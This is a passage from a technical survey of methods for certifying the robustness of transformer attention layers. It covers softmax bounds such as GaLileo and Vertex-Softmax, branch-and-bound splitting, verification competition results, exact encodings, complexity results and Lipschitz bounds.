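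A convex solver could use these curved bounds directly, but attention also contains the two products, and Wei and colleagues leave tight convex bounds for those to future work. In their attention tests they therefore use tangent planes, taken at the midpoint of the score ranges, so the verifier now replaces a curve with a plane only once.

The gain depended heavily on the model. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the older linear bounds certified 30% of 500 test images at a pixel change of 5/256, while the best of the new tangent planes certified 71.6%. On a transformer for film reviews, all the methods certified the same share at the two smallest radii, and at the largest radius the share rose only from 26.4% to 28.2%. No single version was always best. Across 4,500 image tests, the best version certified 2,572 cases, and all versions together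 certified 2,628.

### GaLileo: one plane for all the scores

GaLileo, the 2024 method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, bounds softmax without splitting it up. An attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is smallest at the corner of the score box where its own score is lowest and the others are highest. GaLileo's lower plane equals the weight at that corner. The plane's slope in each direction is the smaller of the derivative at the corner and the average slope along the edge of the box in that direction. GaLileo builds the upper plane the same way from the opposite corner.

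Each slope depends on a single edge, so the work for one plane grows linearly with the number of words. Bounds for functions of one variable usually treat convex, concave and mixed ranges as separate cases. Doing this for n scores would give up to 3ⁿ combinations of cases.

In the two-word example, every method's linear bounds on the two weights have opposite slopes. The slopes cancel when the verifier adds the weights, so the linear bounds recover part of the dependence between them:

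| Bounds on the weights | First weight when the scores are equal | Output when both values are 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate constant ranges | 0.119 to 0.881 | 1.19 to 8.81 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, linear at each step | 0.206 to 0.912 | 2.06 to 9.12 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, one tangent at the end | 0.210 to 0.790 | 2.10 to 7.90 |
| Log-sum-exp, one tangent at the end | 0.324 to 0.665 | 3.24 to 6.65 |
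| GaLileo | 0.329 to 0.671 | 3.29 to 6.71 |
| True value | 0.5 | 5 |

GaLileo's planes are valid in this example, but the published formulas are not sound for every score box. If the first score lies in [1, 2] and the second in [−1, 0], the first weight is smallest at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, where it is 0.731. Raising s₁ to 2 increases the weight by 0.150, and so does lowering s₂ to −1. GaLileo's lower plane adds these increases and reaches 1.03 at s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, but the true weight there is 0.953, because the two changes together raise it by only 0.222. The soundness proof wrongly assumes that the combined change is always at least as large as the sum of the separate ones. Upper planes fail in the mirror-image case, where the weight is small. Using the smallest slope anywhere in the box would make the planes valid but looser.

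This affects how far the measured radii can be trusted. Zhang, Shen and colleagues report average radii between 1.00 and 1.38 times those of the 2020 verifier on SST, and between 1.13 and 2.91 times on Yelp, with similar running times. (The abstract gives a maximum of 3.24.) The largest gains were on six-layer Yelp models. The violation shrinks with the square of the score intervals' width, so it may be negligible at small radii. But a search for the largest certified radius keeps widening those intervals until the proof fails. Unless the code differs from the published formulas, some of the gain could come from invalid bounds. The doubled radius on the six-layer Yelp model is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the 2020 bounds certified only half of the true radius.

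A version of GaLileo built on zonotopes had an ℓ2 radius 11% larger than DeepT's with three layers, 11% smaller with six and 2.7 times as large with twelve. GaLileo's planes do not naturally come in the parallel pairs that a zonotope needs.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also allowed several words to change at once, choosing those with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.337 for one word, 0.149 for two and 0.047 for five.

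### Vertex-Softmax: solving for the output directly

All these methods bound the weights before considering what they will be multiplied by. By the time a backward pass reaches softmax, however, the verifier already knows how the margin depends on the attention output. It can combine that dependence with the bounds on the values to give each position j a fixed coefficient cⱼ. What it then needs is the smallest possible value of

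c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_K a_K

when each of the K scores lies in its own interval. In May 2026, Rezazadeh and Davoodi published an algorithm, Vertex-Softmax, that finds this minimum exactly.

Let yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). An interval for the score sⱼ becomes an interval [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] for yⱼ, with both ends positive, and the expression becomes

R = (Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ)/(Σⱼ yⱼ).

This is a linear-fractional function, one linear function divided by another. The exponentials have disappeared into the limits Lⱼ and Uⱼ.

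**Why the minimum is at a corner.** Hold every coordinate except yᵢ fixed. Write A for the sum of the other terms cⱼyⱼ and D for the sum of the other yⱼ. Then

R = (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D),

and its derivative with respect to yᵢ is

(cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)².

The denominator is positive and the numerator does not contain yᵢ, so as yᵢ increases, R only increases, only decreases, or stays constant. Therefore, yᵢ can be moved to one end of its interval without increasing R. Doing this for each coordinate in turn, starting from any minimum, leads to a corner of the box where R has the same value.

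The sign depends on how cᵢ compares with A/D, the average coefficient of the other positions, weighted by their yⱼ. If cᵢ is below that average, more attention on position i lowers the output, so the output is lowest when that position's score is as high as possible.

**Why K + 1 corners are enough.** A box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, which for 32 words is more than four billion. Let ρ be the minimum of R. For any point in the box,

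R − ρ = Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ / Σⱼ yⱼ.

The left side is never negative and is zero at the minimum. Since the denominator is positive, any y that minimises R also minimises the sum Σⱼ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ. Each term involves only one coordinate, so each yⱼ can be chosen separately. It is best set to its upper bound if cⱼ is below ρ and to its lower bound if cⱼ is above ρ. If cⱼ equals ρ, the choice makes no difference.

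The value of ρ is unknown in advance, but it separates small coefficients from large ones. With the coefficients in increasing order, the best corner must therefore have upper ends for the first m positions and lower ends for the rest, for some m between 0 and K. There are only K + 1 such corners.

The algorithm is then short:

1. Sort the coefficients, keeping each with its score interval.
2. Subtract the largest upper score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged and prevents the exponentials from overflowing.
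3. Compute running totals of Uⱼ and cⱼUⱼ from the left, and of Lⱼ and cⱼLⱼ from the right.
4. For each m from 0 to K, combine the totals into the ratio R for that corner.
5. Return the smallest ratio.

Sorting takes on the order of K log K operations, and the rest of the algorithm takes on the order of K. For an upper bound, the verifier negates the coefficients, runs the same algorithm and negates the result.

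In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, Lⱼ = 0.368 and Uⱼ = 2.718 for every word. The four candidates are:

| m | Scores | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The answer is 0.32, the true minimum over the score box. When every value is 5, every candidate is also 5, and the error in the opening example disappears.

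Parts of this result predate transformers. Researchers in fuzzy-set theory already minimise a weighted average with interval weights, which play the role of yⱼ, by sorting and finding a switch point. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) gives one such algorithm, and *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) credits the method to Karnik and Mendel in 2001. Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe the corner property as classical, but they present the reduction to K + 1 candidates as new, along with its use in attention verification.

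*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) solves a more general problem, in which a linear function of the scores is added to the weighted softmax. This term means that the optimal value of a score can lie strictly inside its interval. The algorithm therefore tries three possibilities for each score (lower end, upper end or between), which gives 3ᴷ cases for K scores.

### What "tightest" means here

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the same information. If a method uses only the coefficients and a separate interval for each score, its bound must hold at every point in the score box. The Vertex-Softmax minimum is attained at one of those points, so any higher bound would be false there.

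The result also covers values with independent intervals, because attention weights are never negative and so the lowest output always uses the lowest value of each cⱼ. It does not cover scores that vary together or scores that vary with the values, and both occur in a real attention head.

**Correlated scores.** In the zonotope example, the scores e² + 1 and e² always differ by 1, so the first weight is always 0.731. Vertex-Softmax uses only the score intervals, [1, 2] and [0, 1]. If the values are 1 and 0, it bounds the output between 0.5 and 0.881. These bounds are exact for scores that vary independently within the intervals, but much too wide for the actual scores.

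All the scores in one row share a query, so some correlation is always present. The difference between two of them is

sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ = qᵢ · (kⱼ − kₖ)/√d.

Bounding this difference as a single quantity cancels anything common to the two keys, which separate intervals cannot do. Zhang et al. and Wei et al. both write softmax in terms of differences, so their bounds can use a tighter range for a difference when one is available.

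Even when the softmax step is exact, the lower bound on the output can be loose if scores and values vary together. Suppose one word's score and value both equal x, where x is in [−1, 1], and the other word's are both 0. The output is x/(1 + e^(−x)), which is never below −0.27. Vertex-Softmax gives a lower bound of −0.73 because it combines the lowest value, at x = −1, with the highest weight, at x = 1. The error is larger than the magnitude of the true minimum.

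### What the exact solution gains

To test the algorithm, Rezazadeh and Davoodi built it into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. Linear bound propagation supplies the score intervals and the coefficients. Vertex-Softmax then solves each row of attention weights separately, and the verifier adds the results. They trained small image classifiers that divide an MNIST digit into patches and treat each patch as a token. Each model has one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. The share of correctly classified test images that each verifier certified was:

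| Task | Tokens | ε | Linear bounds | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or one | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Zero or one | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Zero or one | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Zero or one | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

On the two-class task, the softmax relaxation was clearly a major reason the proofs had failed. The benefit of the exact solution grows with ε because linear bounds on softmax loosen quickly as the score intervals widen. At ε = 0.05, the average lower bound on the margin was −74.5 with linear bounds and −2.1 with the exact solution. The ten-class results stayed low, even though certification rose by a factor of four at the smaller radius. A proof on that task needs a positive margin against nine other classes, and the model was less accurate to begin with.

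Adding a feed-forward network after attention reduced the gain. On pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.02, the share of all test images certified rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. The verifier computed both bounds for each rival class and kept the higher one. In a similar test on MNIST, computing both bounds took 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11. Sorting and comparing the candidates took about 0.02% of the time, and almost all the rest was spent bounding the scores, the values and the later layers.

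The exact step also did well against methods that use far more computing time. On blocks with four tokens, Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared it with tuned linear bounds (α-CROWN) and with a branch-and-bound run limited to 600 seconds per case:

| Setting | Vertex-CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 16, ε = 0.05 | 15 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Width 32, ε = 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
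| Average time per case | 0.03–0.04 s | 1.5–1.8 s | 268–395 s |

In each setting, two of the branch-and-bound failures ended in errors or ran out of memory, and the rest were undecided. The comparison therefore shows only what each tool proved within its budget, and some of the unproved cases may still be provable. On a block with a residual connection at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of cases, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. α-CROWN can tune its bounds through the whole network, while Vertex-CROWN improves only the softmax step.

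### What remains once softmax is exact

A test on synthetic attention problems separates the softmax error from the rest. Rezazadeh and Davoodi generated 600 problems for each of six sequence lengths, with ε = 0.02, and bounded the scores with interval products. They compared Vertex-Softmax with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues on the same score boxes, and ran an attack to find the smallest margin it could reach:

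| Tokens | Certified, log-sum-exp | Certified, Vertex-Softmax | Average lower bound, Vertex-Softmax | Average margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

Vertex-Softmax gave the higher average bound at every length, but it certified no problems at lengths of 32 tokens or more. Because it is exact for the score box, no other sound softmax bound could have certified any of those problems from the same score intervals and coefficients. Certifying them would have required narrower intervals or information about how the scores and values vary together.

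Some of the problems may have had no proof, since the average margin under attack also falls towards zero. Even so, the average lower bound at 128 tokens is 0.54 below the margin the attack reached, compared with 0.46 at four tokens. The score intervals in this test also came from the loosest method available. Sequence length alone does not prevent certification, since the trained two-class MNIST model with 49 tokens reached 92.5% at ε = 0.03 using score intervals from linear bound propagation.

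On instances small enough to check over a dense grid of inputs, Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured where the remaining error came from. With a single row of attention weights, the score box accounted for 0.048 of the gap. Bounding the values separately, which loses their connection to the scores, accounted for 0.157, about three times as much. With two rows and a residual connection, the score boxes accounted for 0.228. Another 0.151 came from minimising each row separately, which allows the two rows to reach their worst cases at different inputs. In a third test, a ReLU network after attention added 0.625. These figures are averages from tiny examples.

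### Keeping the weights tied to the values

To recover that connection, a verifier has to describe the weights and the values with the same variables. Xie and Alanwar's polynomial enclosure of softmax does part of this. It subtracts the scores exactly, as polynomials in shared noise symbols, and passes the differences through polynomial approximations of log-sum-exp and the sigmoid. Every weight is then a polynomial in the same symbols plus an error term, so the verifier can still account for one weight rising as another falls when it subtracts them.

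Zhang and colleagues carry the shared symbols through the second product as well. They approximate each weight by a linear function of the changes in the scores:

aⱼ ≈ aⱼ⁰(1 + ηⱼ − η̄).

Here aⱼ⁰ is the weight at the clean input, ηⱼ is the change in score j, and η̄ is the average change, weighted by the clean weights. The approximate weights still sum to one. The verifier expresses ηⱼ in terms of the input's noise symbols and multiplies the weight and value as polynomials in those symbols, so the product includes the joint effect of any symbol that appears in both.

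In the earlier example with score and value both equal to x, the approximation to the first weight is 0.5 + 0.25x. Multiplying by x gives 0.5x + 0.25x², which has a minimum of −0.25 on [−1, 1], close to the true −0.27 and far from −0.73. The approximation needs an error term to be a bound.

On a small model with eight coordinates, this method and an improved treatment of ReLU together certified 80% of attention patterns in the second layer. A version that reduced each weight to a centre and an independent error certified 25%. With 16 coordinates, the figures were 75% and 4.2%.

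The published error term for the linear approximation is too small in some cases because it depends only on the weight at the clean input and the size of the score changes. For example, suppose there are two words, the first has a clean weight of 0.01, and its score rises by 3 while the other stays fixed. The approximation gives a new weight of 0.040 with an error of at most 0.045, but the true weight is 0.169. A valid error term would be larger, since it would have to account for how quickly softmax can change anywhere in the score range.

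## Splitting the problem and solving it exactly

The methods described so far bound the whole perturbation set at once, so they cannot reduce the error that remains. Branch and bound can reduce it by using more computing time. It splits the range of some quantity in two and bounds the margin from below on each part. A positive bound proves the property on that part, and the verifier continues splitting only the unproved parts.

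### Splitting a product and splitting a ReLU

The mean gap between a product and a McCormick plane is the product of the two half-widths, ε_xε_y, so splitting one factor's range in half halves the gap on each part but can double the number of parts. In the running example, with q in [−1, 2] and k in [1, 3], splitting q at 0.5 reduces the mean gap from 1.5 to 0.75 on each of two parts. Splitting k at 2 as well reduces it to 0.375 on each of four parts.

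Splitting is less effective for an attention score because the score is a sum of many products. If a head has 64 coordinates and their products have equal gaps, splitting one query coordinate halves the gap of one product, which removes only 1/128 of the score's total gap. Halving the total gap would require a split in every product, which could create up to 2⁶⁴ parts.

A verifier can often manage with fewer parts, because it stops splitting a part once it has a proof there. Take the one-word example with q = k = x in [−1, 1], and suppose the margin is x² + 0.15. The verifier splits only q, leaves the range of k unchanged and uses the best mixture of the two lower McCormick planes:

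| Range of q | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.85 | split |
| 0 to 1 | −0.18 | split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.35 | proved |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.05 | split |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.15 | proved |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.04 | proved |

The negative half of the range gives the same bounds, so the proof needs six parts. Splitting every part three times would have produced eight.

Splitting the input x instead of q would have narrowed both factors together. On [0, 1] both are non-negative, so even interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of x², which is 0, and two parts are enough. This works well for inputs with few coordinates. Halving every coordinate's range gives 32 parts for five coordinates, but 2³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 colour values of a small image.

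A ReLU needs only one split. In the toy network from the first section, y = x₁ − 2x₂ lies between −3 and 3, and linear bounds put the margin x₁ − h + 1.5 at 0.5 or more. Splitting y at zero leaves two cases:

- If y ≤ 0, then h = 0 and the margin is x₁ + 1.5, which is at least 2.5.
- If y ≥ 0, then h = y and the margin is 2x₂ + 1.5, which is at least 1.5.

The lower of these, 1.5, is the exact minimum. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so splitting there removes its error. If a network's only nonlinear steps are n ReLUs, it is linear on each of at most 2ⁿ parts, so the splitting must end. A product, however, stays curved no matter how narrow its ranges become. Enough splitting can still prove a property whose smallest margin is positive, but if the smallest margin is exactly zero, a verifier could keep splitting forever.

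### GenBaB: what to split and where

Most branch-and-bound verifiers were built for ReLU networks. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in their 2024 paper, can split the input of any nonlinear function, including a multiplication. It first tries linear bound propagation on the whole problem. If that fails, it keeps a pool of unproved parts and repeatedly takes some out, splits them, bounds the pieces and puts back any that remain unproved.

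GenBaB splits quantities rather than operations because one quantity can feed several operations. In attention, each query coordinate is multiplied by the matching coordinate of every key, so in a 32-word sentence, splitting one query coordinate narrows the rectangles of 32 products, one in each of 32 scores.

The best quantity to split is the one that raises the final bound most, but running a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the result with a shortcut. During the first attempt, it stores linear bounds that express each candidate directly in terms of the input. Splitting a quantity changes only the planes or lines of the operations that use it. GenBaB updates those, carries the bound back to the split quantity, and then substitutes the stored bounds to reach the input. An older rule for ReLU networks discards the linear terms instead of making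 this substitution. On a four-layer network with sine activations, replacing the older rule with the shortcut raised the number of proofs from 9 to 56 out of 100.

A ReLU should be split at zero, but other functions have no obvious split point. Before verification starts, GenBaB goes through a grid of possible ranges between −5 and 5. For each range, it finds the split that leaves the least total space between the upper and lower bounds and saves it in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the same table works for every image.

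For a product on its own, this rule always gives the midpoint. The space between the upper and lower McCormick planes is proportional to the square of the width of x, so splitting that width into w₁ and w₂ leaves a total proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when the two widths are equal. The table is more useful for functions such as the exponential, whose curvature varies along the range.

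To save time, GenBaB recomputes only the range it has just split and keeps the other intermediate ranges from the first attempt. Narrowing a query's range in the first layer therefore does not narrow the rectangles in the second layer.

### What splitting gains on attention

The four vision transformers in the experiment have one or two layers and use ReLU in their feed-forward networks. As described earlier, the test set contains only images that fixed linear bounds could not certify and an attack could not break. With up to 300 seconds per image, the numbers of proofs were:

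| Layers | Heads | Images | DeepT | Tuned bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242 out of 300, a far larger gain than tuned planes achieved alone. Splitting only ReLUs reached 235, and splitting every other kind of operation as well, including both attention products, the exponentials and the divisions, added only seven more. This fits how the splits work, since each ReLU split removes an error entirely while each product split only halves one. The result may not carry over to larger perturbations, where the rectangles for the products are wider, or to networks without ReLU.

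Splitting also left many images undecided on the largest of three single-layer attention networks that Wei and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits. At a pixel change of 0.02, GenBaB certified 232 of 500 images, compared with 206 for Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds and 176 for α,β-CROWN without splitting. An attack broke only 18 images, so 250 remained undecided. On the medium-sized network, GenBaB certified 455 of a possible 479.

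Tighter bounds can also save a great deal of splitting, as the comparison between Vertex-Softmax and a 600-second branch-and-bound run showed.

### Vision transformers in the verification competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the annual competition's vision-transformer benchmark. It contains two networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. One has two layers and divides each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each has three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters, and classifies about 60% of unperturbed images correctly. Both use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Batch normalisation's scaling factors are fixed after training, so it is an affine step during verification.

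There are 100 images per network, each with a time limit of 100 seconds, and every colour value may change by up to 1/255. The team removed most of the images that an attack could break, along with those that plain linear bounds could easily certify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these results:

| Tool | Proved, out of 200 |
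|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 |
| PyRAT | 83 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 |

None of the other four tools scored on this benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample. The 75 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided may be robust, or they may have counterexamples that the attack missed even with 1,000 random restarts.

In the same competition, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 cases on convolutional networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, also within 100 seconds each. These networks are at least 30 times larger than the transformers, but the share of settled cases was almost the same. The comparison is rough because the convolutional networks had been trained with linear bounds, which makes them easier to verify, and because 29 of the settled cases were counterexamples.

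The number of inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some built with vision transformers, but only five inputs may vary. All three tools that scored on the vision-transformer benchmark solved all 21 image-generator cases. With only five inputs, it is practical for a verifier to split the input itself. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

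The 2026 competition kept the same two networks and 200 images but moved the benchmark from the extended track to the regular one, which requires votes from at least half of the participating teams. The tool that finished second overall, vibecheck, also relies on splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers wrote it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

Splitting can be slow even in networks without attention. On a wide seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN left 14% of 10,000 cases undecided after up to 1,000 seconds each.

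### An exact encoding with sparsemax

Another option is to encode the whole network in a general optimisation solver and find the nearest input that changes the answer. The distance to that input is the true radius. Softmax's exponentials make this difficult, so *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaces softmax with sparsemax.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 0.5 and 0, the threshold is −0.25 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. For scores of 1 and 0, the threshold is 0 and the weights are 1 and 0. In the two-word head from the first section, the first word would therefore give the second a weight of 0, and the output would be 2 instead of 1.19.

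For a fixed set of scores above the threshold, each weight is a linear function of the scores. Liao and colleagues use binary variables to sort the scores, to mark those that receive positive weight, and to represent the ReLUs. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain as quadratic constraints. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solves the resulting mixed-integer quadratically constrained program with its own form of branch and bound. The answer is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

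The verified network warns drivers that a car is about to leave its lane. It reads 14 measurements at each of ten time steps and has one layer with two attention heads of four coordinates each. Only the measurements at the last time step could vary, yet the program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. On five test inputs, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds and sometimes reached the one-hour limit.

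Two changes reduced the average to 223 seconds. The first computes tighter ranges for the sparsemax weights. The second searches outwards from the original input in steps, so each search covers a smaller range of distances. If time runs out, the distance already searched is still a valid lower bound on the true radius.

Exact radii allow a fair comparison of two networks' robustness, because the results don't depend on how loose the bounds are. Liao and colleagues trained five transformers and five networks of similar size without attention, and tested each on 20 inputs. The networks without attention were robust at a radius of 0.01 in all 100 cases, but the transformers were robust in only 69. In this application, at least, the transformers' smaller radii reflect a real weakness.

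This approach requires changing the model. Replacing softmax with sparsemax did not reduce accuracy here (98.3%, compared with 98.0% for softmax), but a proof for a sparsemax network does not apply to an existing model that uses softmax. Liao and colleagues also removed the division from layer normalisation, and their largest networks had about 1,600 neurons.

### Attention without softmax

Removing softmax altogether gives "lightning" self-attention, which uses the scores themselves as weights:

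oᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ.

Queries, keys and values are linear in the input, so each term is a product of three linear functions and the output is a cubic polynomial. With a single word and q = k = v = x, the output is x³. If a linear function of the output decides between two classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where a cubic polynomial equals zero.

The true ℓ2 radius is the distance from the input to the nearest point on this boundary. At that point, the line to the input meets the boundary at a right angle. This condition can be written as a system of polynomial equations, so an exact method can find every solution, discard the complex ones and keep the nearest real one.

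The Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, is the number of complex solutions for a typical input. A circle has an ED degree of 2 because the nearest and farthest points both satisfy the condition. For a typical cubic boundary in n dimensions, the ED degree is 3(2ⁿ − 1), which is 12,285 when n is 12.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* and *A Numerical Study of Robustness Verification for Lightning Self-Attention* use the ED degree to measure how hard exact verification is. In the second paper, the ED degrees it computed were far below those of typical cubics and varied systematically with the sequence length, the embedding and output dimensions, and the rank of the attention matrix. The structure of attention therefore makes the exact problem simpler than its cubic form suggests. The number of real solutions depends on the input, and the study maps the regions where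 it changes for a small model.

Lightning attention loses more of softmax's properties than sparsemax does. Its weights can be negative and do not sum to one, and doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. The polynomial's degree triples with each layer, so 12 attention layers would give a degree of 531,441, even without feed-forward networks. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep polynomial networks, attention, and distances other than ℓ2 among its open problems.

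### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations are a natural way to bound quadratic terms. They replace each product of two variables with a new variable, then arrange 1, the original variables and the new variables in a symmetric matrix that must be positive semidefinite. This condition always holds when the new variables equal the true products. For a single variable x, with X standing for x², it reduces to X ≥ x².

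This relaxation solves the earlier one-word examples exactly. It gives lower bounds of 0, −0.25 and −1 on x², x² + x and x² + 2x, while neither tuned planes nor zonotopes achieved all three. For the sum q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂, with each variable in [−1, 1], it gives an upper bound of 2√2, or about 2.83. The true maximum is 2, and McCormick's planes give 4.

The difficulty is the size of the matrix. In the architecture that Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020, a 32-word sentence enters each layer as 8,192 coordinates, so the matrix for one layer would have about 67 million entries.

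Liao and colleagues list semidefinite programming among the common methods for verifying neural networks in general, but the only two transformer verifiers they knew of in 2022 used linear bounds and zonotopes. Semidefinite programming also does not appear in the descriptions of any of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. It is unclear whether its tighter bounds would justify the computation it needs for attention.

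### How hard the exact problem is

Exact verification is already NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Shi, Jin and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). A competition benchmark illustrates this by encoding instances of a logic problem called 3-SAT as networks. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the ReLU of c − a − b is 1 when that clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the failures, so finding an input with no failures solves the problem. A second output rules out input values between 0 and 1.

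Products are hard even without a ReLU. Let the embeddings of two words, x and y, vary independently with every coordinate in [−1, 1]. Apart from the constant √d, their attention score is xᵀWy, where W combines the query and key matrices. Finding its largest value is NP-hard, because it can solve the max-cut problem, which asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them:

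1. Choose W so that xᵀWx is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges of the graph.
2. Give each node in one group the value 1 and each node in the other −1. Every edge between the groups then adds 4 to xᵀWx, and every other edge adds 0.
3. For this W, xᵀWy is never larger than both xᵀWx and yᵀWy, so using two different words gives no advantage.
4. The largest score is therefore four times the largest possible number of edges between the groups.

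This argument requires a head about as wide as the embedding, and it depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If each word moves within an ℓ2 ball around zero, the largest score is the largest singular value of W times the product of the two radii, which is easy to compute.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP. It does not imply that the time must grow exponentially, and we can infer little from it about a particular network. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 of the competition's logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

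The results are stronger when the input can have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every idealised encoder of the kind common in theoretical work, whether the encoder accepts at least one input. For encoders with fixed-width arithmetic, as on real computers, they found settings where the problem is decidable. In some of these it is NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method whether or not P = NP.

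Robustness verification usually fixes the input length. With fixed-width arithmetic, the perturbation set is then finite, so the problem is decidable in principle, although checking the inputs one by one is rarely feasible.

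## Sensitivity bounds, redesigned attention and randomized smoothing

The methods described so far follow the computation through attention step by step. Another approach uses a single number, called a Lipschitz constant, to limit how much the output of a layer or a whole network can change per unit change of the input. If the margin at the clean input is M and the margin has Lipschitz constant L, the margin stays positive at every distance below M/L from that input, so M/L is a certified radius.

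In the toy network from the first section, the margin x₁ − h + 1.5 is 3.5 at the clean input. The simplest way to find L is to add the constants of the parts. The direct path from x₁ contributes 1, and the path through h = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) contributes √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, so L = 3.24 and the ℓ2 radius is 1.08. But the two paths partly cancel, so the slope of the margin never exceeds 2. Using L = 2 gives 1.75, which is the exact radius.

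Real classifiers compute a separate score for each class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the ℓ2 radius for these classifiers as M/(√2 L), where L is the constant for the vector of scores. The √2 accounts for one score falling while another rises. Once L is known, a certificate requires one ordinary run of the network. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a bound on L. The constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

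### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Take three words with single-coordinate embeddings 0, c and −c, and let the query, key and value matrices all be the number 1. The first word's query is 0, so all its scores are 0, each weight is ⅓ and the output is 0. If the first word moves slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards c and away from −c. The slope of its output at this point is

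(1 + 2c²)/3.

The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, and no single number bounds it for every c. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this happens in any dot-product attention layer whose weight matrices are not zero. It happens because the query is multiplied by keys that can be as large as the input allows.

A robustness proof needs a Lipschitz constant only for the perturbation set, not for every possible input. Attention always has a finite constant on a closed and bounded set, but Kim and colleagues warn that it may be too large to be useful, and that the set of possible inputs to each layer depends on the layers before it. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024) studies these local constants and gives a bound that grows with the square of the largest embedding's length and with the square root of the number of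 words.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that also depends on the attention weights. In this bound, a factor between 0 and ½ multiplies the part of the slope that comes from changes in those weights. The factor is ½ when two words share all the attention equally, 0.02 when one of two words receives 99% of it, and 1/32 when 32 words share it equally. On a large vision transformer, the bound was tighter than those from earlier formulas in every head and layer.

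The bound gives the slope at one input, but a certificate needs the largest slope anywhere in the perturbation set. Yudin and colleagues used the bound to train smoother models. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 13.1% to 18.9% under a four-step gradient attack with pixel changes of up to 4/255. Under a stronger combination of attacks limited to 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, so most test images were still not robust despite the smaller slope at those images.

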